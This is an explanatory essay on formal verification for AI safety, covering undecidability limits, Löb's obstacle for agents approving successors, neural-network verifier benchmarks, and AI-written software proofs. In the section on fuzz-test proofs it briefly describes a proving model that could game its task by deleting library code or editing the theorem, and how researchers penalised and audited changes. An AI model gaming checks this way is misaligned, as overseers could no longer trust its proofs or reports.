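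Yao says that the difficulty extends to realistic safety requirements, such as one failure in a billion, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the input length in bits. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if the inputs have at most 29 bits, and a computer can test all 537 million of those. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below one in a billion, by the same arithmetic as for the sorting function.

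The geometric proof in *The Alignment Trap* is wrong. It is supposed to show that robustly safe networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all parameters. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters and argues that a tiny change can always push it below the required level. But if the margin is above that level, continuity guarantees that all sufficiently small changes leave it there. For example, if a network outputs wx + b for x between 0 and 1, and positive outputs are unsafe, then the network with w = 0 and b = −1 is safe, and so is every network with w between −0.4 and 0.4 and b between −1.4 and −0.6. Another of Yao's theorems gives the share of safe policies as 2 to the power −2ᵐ, but it assumes that exactly one function is safe. If the only requirement were to avoid one particular output on one particular input, half of all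 yes-or-no functions would be safe.

### Deploying only what comes with a proof

The standard reply to these theorems is that they concern all programs, while an engineer needs a proof about one. Rice's theorem shows that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program lacks a proof. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point to invariants, like those in the seL4 proof, as the usual way to prove one program safe. An engineer who cannot find a suitable invariant can change the program.

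Pérez-Acle states the reply exactly. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the set of programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A that a machine can check and that satisfies

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

P itself can be undecidable as long as some checkable A fits between the two. The Linux kernel uses this kind of gatekeeper for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. Its verifier admits only extensions it can prove safe. In another scheme, proof-carrying code, the author supplies the proof along with the program. An adversary gains nothing by writing a self-referential program, because a sound gatekeeper rejects it.

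The reply shows that the theorems don't rule out verified AI, but not that a verified system can be capable and useful. That depends on how much a checkable A leaves out. Pérez-Acle measured this for tiny machines. The simplest safety rule, which requires that the forbidden operation appear nowhere, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods leave out less. On 483,641 short programs, sound checks certified 98.2% for safety. For confidentiality, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. These figures are weak evidence about trained networks, because training does not optimize for a provable result unless someone designs the system for verification.

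More capable AI can find more of the proofs that exist, but it does not remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which a model proposes proofs and a checker tests them. They prove that, for any computable model and any computable rule for when to stop, the loop stops without finding a proof for infinitely many provable statements. So when a search fails, the engineer cannot tell whether the system is unsafe, whether it is safe but has no proof, or whether the search ended too soon.

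In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building only AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. A feed-forward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always stops. If its inputs have L bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ of them and check the results with a judge function, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so it could still run forever. In a preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state it cannot leave.

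Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always stop, if the number of possible inputs is infinite. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some machine M for n steps, and outputs "harm" if M has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but it outputs "harm" for some n exactly when M eventually stops, so deciding whether it is safe in general would require solving the halting problem.

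Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method. The system runs the judge function on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default, so the system meets the judge's standard by construction. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining the judge.

A generous cap on running time reduces capability little, but it hardly helps with checking. A model that reads 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs. The preprint's suggested limit for a practical check is about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. A lift controller could meet that limit, but a software agent could not, because its final state includes whatever code it has written. The restriction therefore reduces capability most when it is strict enough to make verification practical.

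### Approving a successor

In all of these arguments, someone outside the AI system does the verifying. A system that improves itself might have to verify its own replacement, and a different theorem limits that. Let □φ mean that a theory T proves the statement φ. One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only says that T's proofs can be trusted. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can do so only when it already proves φ:

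if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose such a theory T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that T proves φ. If "φ is false" is added to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. It therefore proves its own consistency, because the new axiom causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

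Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applied this to an agent that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. Suppose the agent considers handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions it already proves safe. If T allowed it for all actions, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent could still check the successor's actions one by one in advance, but then it would gain little from a faster successor.

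One partial answer is to give the agent a stronger theory than its successor. An agent that reasons in T plus the axiom "T is consistent" can approve a successor that reasons in T, at least for claims that something never happens. Kang and Kim explain that consistency is enough for such claims because, if T proved that a violation never happens and one did happen, T would also prove the violation, since the run can be checked step by step, and so T would be inconsistent. But every handover uses up one such axiom, so an agent that starts with ten of them can approve a chain of only ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also studied ways to continue the chain indefinitely, but these have other problems. In one, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent that has to press a button puts it off forever because each generation proves that a later one will press it.

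An agent can also avoid relying on its successor's proofs by approving any successor that runs inside a compartment enforced by a verified kernel such as seL4. This works only for properties the compartment can enforce, such as which memory the successor can change.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, instead of relying on proof, and revises them as it computes for longer. The paper treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It proves that such an algorithm comes to trust its later self, in the sense that if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement about 90% or more. Löb's theorem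 does not forbid this, because the algorithm is never certain of its own reliability. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the algorithm needs, and the algorithm is far too slow for real use. The guarantee also covers only the same algorithm with more computing time, whereas a self-improving system might replace itself with a different program.

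## How large a neural network can be verified?

The theorems about all programs don't rule out proofs about a single trained network. But the computation needed for such a proof grows quickly with the size of the network, and nobody has stated most of what people want from a large model as a property that could be proved.

A verification problem consists of a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a condition on the output. The condition is usually linear, for example that the score for "person" exceeds the score for every other label. The verifier has to show that

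for every x in X, f(x) satisfies the condition.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that, in practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. A verifier that rules out every counterexample has proved the property.

### Two units and one split

Researchers call a unit's rule of replacing negative numbers with zero ReLU, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input and two such units:

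y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Interval arithmetic, the kind of range calculation that Astrée applies to flight software, puts the first term between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. So y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is true but too weak to prove the claim. The bound is loose because it combines the first term at x = 1 with the second term at some x below 0.5, even though x must have the same value in both terms.

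Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5 the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds.

The split works because the network is linear once each unit is fixed as active or inactive. A unit is undecided if its input can fall on either side of zero within the region. With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10^90 for n = 300. Many of these combinations never occur, but the number that do can still grow exponentially with n.

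### Exact solving and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes the solver as treating each unit's input and output as separate variables whose values can be temporarily inconsistent. The solver then corrects the inconsistencies, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when necessary.

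Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by turning logical formulas into networks. The formulas consist of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false. More units can add up the clauses and exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that quickly found counterexamples in every network would then quickly solve every such formula, and no known method can do that. Like the other worst-case results, this leaves open how hard the networks are that people actually train.

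The test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation of the two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, and the instruction with the lowest score becomes the advice. One property requires that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In 2017 these networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could analyse. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Such checks are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which each of the 186 ACAS Xu checks had a limit of 116 seconds.

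### Bounds first, splits where needed

Newer verifiers start by computing bounds and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose. Interval arithmetic takes little computation, but its looseness compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing a tighter method with interval arithmetic at some of the inner layers. The final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

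The tighter method, CROWN, expresses each bound as a linear function of the original input, so it keeps track of terms that depend on the same x. If an undecided unit has an input z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

In the example above, this gives y ≤ x − λ(x − 0.5). The bound is 1 when λ = 0, the same as from intervals, and 0.5 when λ = 1, which is exact and requires no split. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good parameters.

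Even the best slopes can leave the bound too loose. The function y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75) has a maximum of 0.25 on the same range, but the best bound of this kind is 0.375. Branch and bound splits an undecided unit into its active and inactive cases and computes new bounds for each. Splitting the first unit at x = 0.5 gives y = 0 on the left and a bound of exactly 0.25 on the right, so the second unit doesn't need to be split. On larger networks, leaving units unsplit can save an enormous number of cases, though in the worst case the verifier must still check exponentially many.

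The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps and handles thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It has won the competition every year since 2021. Memory is one of its limits, because the standard version must fit the network's weights and the matrices for the bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a test network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and more than a billion weights, using 27 gigabytes on one GPU, or half as much on each of two. Having a billion weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent computing a bound, but the experiment measured memory use on a network with one hidden layer. Large models have many layers, and the bounds can loosen as they pass through them.

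Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this makes it less accurate. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% kept the correct label under every allowed change. At 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of these images correctly. In 60,000 checks on networks trained this way, including some for a harder set of photographs, 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

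*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) similarly argues that limiting how strongly a whole language model can react to changes in its input weakens the selective attention that makes these models capable. The resulting certificates also cover only tiny changes.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids this analysis of the network's interior. It starts from any classifier f and builds a new classifier g. To label an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x and chooses the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this construction. If f gives the leading label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g keeps that label for every input within a distance of

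R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.32. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the leading label with probability p, the most fragile has a flat boundary, and the change moves x straight towards it. Noisy copies of x fall on the near side of this boundary with probability p, so the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Until x has moved that far, more than half of its noisy copies still get the same label.

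Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by running f on many noisy copies of the input. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, a tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives an R of about 0.62 when σ = 0.25. The theorem is certain, but an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. More samples make this less likely but never impossible, as with sampling bounds on a model's failure rate.

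Because the method only needs to run the network, it was applied to larger problems early. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee covers g, not the original network f, and each answer from g requires many runs of f.

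### What the competitions measured

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what exact methods can do. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a set of problems sets its time limits, which normally total six hours. In 2026 the limit was 20 seconds for each sentence-classification problem and 100 seconds for many image problems. The 18 problems about the largest network had limits averaging 20 minutes.

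*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,082. No other tool scored higher on any of the 16 sets once the organisers allowed for small rounding errors. In 2026, the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and the same tool solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The increase is weak evidence of faster progress because it partly reflects the larger number of problems.

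The 94% is also less impressive than it looks, since nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, solved 46% of all problems by trying a standard attack and then computing bounds without any splitting. The stronger tools' advantage came from proofs, of which SuperSimple found only 544.

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and most had fewer than ten million. The smallest was one of a set of artificial networks that encode logical formulas. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that has been the largest network in the competition since it was added in 2022. The task for VGG-16 is to determine whether limited changes to an image, affecting anything from a single pixel to the whole image, can change its label.

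The verifiers themselves have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 such answers after a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN had one. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which real machines do not perform. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not another. As a long-term goal, they want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

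The labour needed to build a verifier has fallen more visibly than the size limit has risen. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It beat tools that research groups had developed for years, though on the same networks rather than larger ones.

### Transformers and current model sizes

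Large language models are transformers, networks whose attention steps let each word's representation draw on those of other words. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so fixing which units are active no longer makes the network linear, and good bounds are harder to find. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers deliberately shrank them and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. The two models label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The competition's image generators, some of which also contain transformers, have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

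Researchers have certified some properties of parts of real language models. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies limits on how much small input changes can alter the output of selected sublayers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. For the model as a whole, it relies on errors measured on sample prompts and claims no guarantee for all inputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries bounds through every layer of transformers up to the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The certificates extend findings about the model's internal workings from one input to a small neighbourhood around it. Layer normalisation confines each of its outputs to a fixed range, and the method uses this to keep the bounds from growing without limit. In the smallest GPT-2, the range extends about 28 times a learned scale factor in either direction, whatever the input, so a bound that falls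 back on it gives little information.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's scale, the one that handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program. It then proves properties of the altered model over 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

| Network | Parameters | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one network | 13,000 | Advice within stated ranges of flight conditions |
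| Vision transformers in Ladner and colleagues | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| TinyLlama sublayer in *BlockCert* | About 35 million (calculated from the model's layout) | Sensitivity to small changes near given inputs |
| Smallest GPT-2, the scale reached in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | About 124 million | Internal findings near one input |
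| VGG-16 in Ladner and colleagues | 138 million | Label under limited pixel changes |
| Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025 | 1 trillion (published) | No comparable result |
| Leading closed models of 2026 | Probably trillions (outside estimates; developers do not publish sizes) | No comparable result |

Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. These ratios understate the gap, because the results for the larger verified networks are mostly weaker. The upper limit may soon rise, as the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT published ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models, in September 2026. Compact proofs are another attempt to reduce the computation, using an understanding of a network's internals to shorten the argument.

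### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would still need a specification. Most image properties in the competition require the network to keep the same label when the input changes slightly. This makes sense for photographs, because changing each pixel slightly doesn't change what they show. It works less well for text, because adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewording it completely can preserve it.

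The competition's safeNLP problems show how far researchers have come with text. One of the two datasets concerns medical questions to chatbots, where bad advice could hurt someone. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, partly with a language model. Another model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and they drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier must prove that a classifier with 128 hidden units assigns the right class to every point in the box. The proof does not cover the model that produced the numbers, and the box may miss new rewordings or include sentences with a different meaning. The property also covers only how the classifier sorts a sentence, not what a chatbot answers.

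Nobody has a comparable formula for "does not deceive" or "does not help with a weapon". A definition of deception would have to compare what a model tells the user with the information represented inside it, and researchers cannot yet read that information reliably. Help with a weapon may use the same sentences as a chemistry lesson, so a definition would have to account for the reader's purpose and what the reader already has.

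One way around this is to use a second network as the judge. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve several networks, such as "for every prompt in X, the judge scores the model's answer as harmless". The image-generator problems already work this way. A generator has to draw a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance in the picture. But a proof would show only that the judge scores the model's answers as harmless. If the judge gives that score to some harmful answers, the model could give all of them and the theorem would still hold.

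### Small controllers

Engineers who verify networks for aircraft and vehicles do not need a formula for deception, because their requirements come from physics or operating rules. Their networks have few inputs, and each input is a physical quantity. In the cersyve competition problems, the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the input region being checked covers every state of the controlled system within fixed limits. The verifier must prove that the states the network marks as safe satisfy the safety constraint, and that the system never leaves these states once in them. This is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof, and it is much stronger than a statement about small changes to one photograph.

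Industry has taken some interest. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the aircraft checks in a commercial toolbox as one step before deployment.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* and found little real-world validation. The proofs also depend on how accurately engineers model the physical system. For one drone controller in the competition, a second neural network approximates the drone's motion, so the theorem guarantees stability only for that approximation.

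A small verified classifier could also filter inputs before they reach a larger, unverified model, as the safeNLP researchers suggest. The guarantee would cover the filter's decisions inside the boxes, but not the larger model's behavior on the inputs the filter lets through.

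## How much has AI cut the cost of proving software correct?

Proofs about ordinary software have become much cheaper since late 2025, because language models can now write them. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that this would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann argued that developers of most software had expected bugs to cost less than the proofs that would exclude them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs. Cheaper proofs would therefore make verification worthwhile for many more programs. A specialist still had to guide the models then, but Kleppmann thought full automation might come within a few years. By October 2026, AI agents were proving some properties of existing programs without a hand-written specification.

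### Propose, check, repeat

Each agent uses a language model to write a proof of a given theorem and a proof assistant to check it. If a step fails, the proof assistant returns an error message showing where the proof failed and what remained to be proved at that point. The model revises the proof until the proof assistant accepts it or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model is proving that insertion sort works, and it proposes the lemma that inserting a number into any list gives a sorted list. The lemma is false, since inserting 2 into the list 3, 1 gives 2, 3, 1. The checker rejects every attempt to prove it, and the error message shows an unproved step that holds only if the original list is sorted. The model adds that condition, and the proof goes through. The false lemma wasted some computing time but did not affect the finished theorem. Citing a lemma that doesn't exist is just as harmless,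 because the checker finds nothing under that name. Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker catches such mistakes.

However, the checker verifies only the proof. A model that can edit the theorem or the program can make its task easier, so people have to control or audit those changes.

Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof contains or how long and ugly it is, as long as it exists. The two exceptions Langley mentions are that a badly organised proof is hard to repair when the code changes, and that a very complicated one can exhaust the checker's memory.

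In 2025, AI models could already prove many small programs correct. Bursuc and colleagues built a benchmark in which models had to write new programs that met a given specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The larger projects of 2026 worked on software that people already use.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest of these projects, a collaboration between the AI developer and Theorem, a formal-methods company. The project started from fuzzing, a kind of testing in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source libraries. For each library, developers write one or more fuzz harnesses, small programs that pass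 these inputs to the library's functions.

The researchers turned each harness into a theorem of the following form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program run on x ends normally.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a check the programmers wrote into the code). The theorem also covers every response the modelled operating system might give.

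In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler combines the library and the harness into a single file of machine instructions for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, the compiler also inserts checks that turn silent errors, such as reading past the end of an array, into crashes. Software then generates the theorem from this file and from formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux processes. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new theorem for Claude to prove about the patched version.

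A model could abuse this by deleting most of the library, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

The finished proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. They come to about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The count of 239 includes only successes, and Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove.

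Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Lim and colleagues mention others that appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, which fuzzers rarely try because long inputs are slow to run. Random testing is also unlikely to find bugs that depend on rare values. If a bug appears only when four particular bytes have one particular value, a random input has a one in 2³² (about four billion) chance of triggering it. At 1,000 inputs a second, that takes 50 days on average. Modern fuzzers do better by favouring inputs that reach new code, but they can still miss the bug, whereas a proof has to cover that case.

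### A 391-line parser

One example from the project is a parser for JSON, a text format for data such as {"age": 7}. The parser has 391 lines of code, and its proof has about 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 for every line of code. The seL4 proof had 23 lines for each line of C. The proof of the CompCert compiler has eight lines for each line of code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

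The argument about such a parser is simple at the level of source code. Suppose the parser is at position i in a text of n characters and runs a loop to skip spaces. The proof needs the loop invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n. If the loop checks that i is less than n before reading each character, it never reads past the end.

Machine code has no variables called i and n, only registers and memory addresses. The proof has to establish where each number is stored after every instruction, and that no other instruction has overwritten it or the text. JSON allows lists inside lists, so a 64 MB input can consist of more than 60 million opening brackets. A parser that calls itself once for each bracket would run out of memory for the calls, so the proof must also show that the program stops before this happens.

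The file also contains the parts of the standard C library that the parser uses, and the proof has to cover those too. The Russian open-source news site OpenNET reports, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), that a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. The parser's proof is about the same length, which suggests that proof length depends more on the size of the compiled file than on the 391 lines of source code.

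Proof length is no longer a useful measure of labour. By Kleppmann's figures, verifying seL4 took half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, a 391-line program would take one person almost a working year. Claude's proof is far longer than anything people would write for such a program, but nobody had to write it or needs to read it.

### Never crashing and being correct

Claude proved a much weaker property than the seL4 team did. A JSON parser that rejected every text as invalid would never crash, so it would satisfy the theorem. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress the input, decompress the result and fail if the output differs from the original input, in which case the proof shows that no data is lost. But a compressor that copied its input unchanged would also pass.

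Many security holes cause no crash. For example, a program can run normally while showing one customer another customer's invoice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Lim and colleagues object that the theorems are narrow even for crashes, because a fuzz harness usually calls the library in one fixed way. In an example they constructed, a program opens a stream of data and reads from it in pieces. The reading function mistakenly limits each request to the stream's total length instead of the length that remains. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read the two lengths are equal, so the bug has no effect, and the theorem holds for every input up to 64 MB. But if a program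 reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, so the function copies 16 bytes from beyond the end.

This library is invented, so the example doesn't show how often real libraries have such a gap. Lim and colleagues propose closing the gap with harnesses that turn the input bytes into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. A proof would then apply to every program that follows the rules. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to other researchers. The proofs will be harder, because they must cover call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls. The seL4 team spent most of its labour on invariants of this kind.

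AI has also produced some proofs of stronger properties, mostly where a good specification already existed. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Python has no official formal definition, so no proof could show that this description was right, and the researchers had to test it. OpenNET reports that they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

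Andrews and Zhang are attempting the same for CPython itself in *Formalizing CPython* (2026). Their agents copy each function into Lean line by line, test the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. A function counts as finished only when another agent has reviewed it. By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of those bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems cover more than the absence of crashes, but they describe the Lean copies, and only testing connects the copies to the program people run.

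### Ordinary processors

The theorems from Anthropic and Theorem apply to a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and its file contains all the library code it needs. Most people instead run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, as a separate file.

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began working on x86 in mid-September 2026 and six weeks later published a Lean proof about a complete x86 program that includes glibc. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) explains why this is harder than working with the RISC-V code that Anthropic and Theorem used. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the chosen processor, with 45 jumps, while the RISC-V routine in Anthropic and Theorem's simpler library has 14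 instructions and four jumps. A simple C program on x86 also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts.

The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows for a crash during start-up, and it assumes a specific processor model and no outside interference with the program. So far this is a small-scale demonstration, but the proof covers code that real Linux machines run.

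### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind tried to prove a stronger property of one program. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Five people supervised the work for four weeks. According to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts decided what to prove and the agents found the proofs.

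EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a compiled test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, not the whole of Signal's library. It does not cover features such as group chats. It also assumes perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the key. If someone broke one of the ciphers, the theorem would still be true but the messages would be readable. The proof rules out a more common kind of failure, in which the cipher is sound but the code uses it wrongly.

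DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failed search for a proof of security, but two known bugs are a small test.

The published line counts differ by a factor of two. Kohli and Chaudhuri report more than three million lines of proof written to verify the protections. Schock reports more than six million, and EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million lines generated. The larger figures may include drafts, supporting material or the proofs about the altered versions, so three million is the safer figure for the verification itself. Schock says people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. If this refers to the Lean code, they had at least 30,000 lines to read.

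Signal is also working with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, on a separate project called Signal Shot. According to Lean FRO (2026), the project aims to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation. A proof about Rust code is easier for programmers to relate to their own work, but unlike a proof about machine instructions, it relies on the compiler being correct.

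### Long proofs in mathematics

The loop can go far when people agree on the statement to be proved, as an example from mathematics shows. Anthropic reports that in 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a model produces).

At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, the output for Fermat's Last Theorem would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents read. Individuals can formalise smaller results. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions for three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes). *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude formalised a recent paper in financial mathematics, a field Traytel knew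 little about. Claude finished in three weeks on one consumer subscription, writing more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle, while Traytel mostly just encouraged it to continue.

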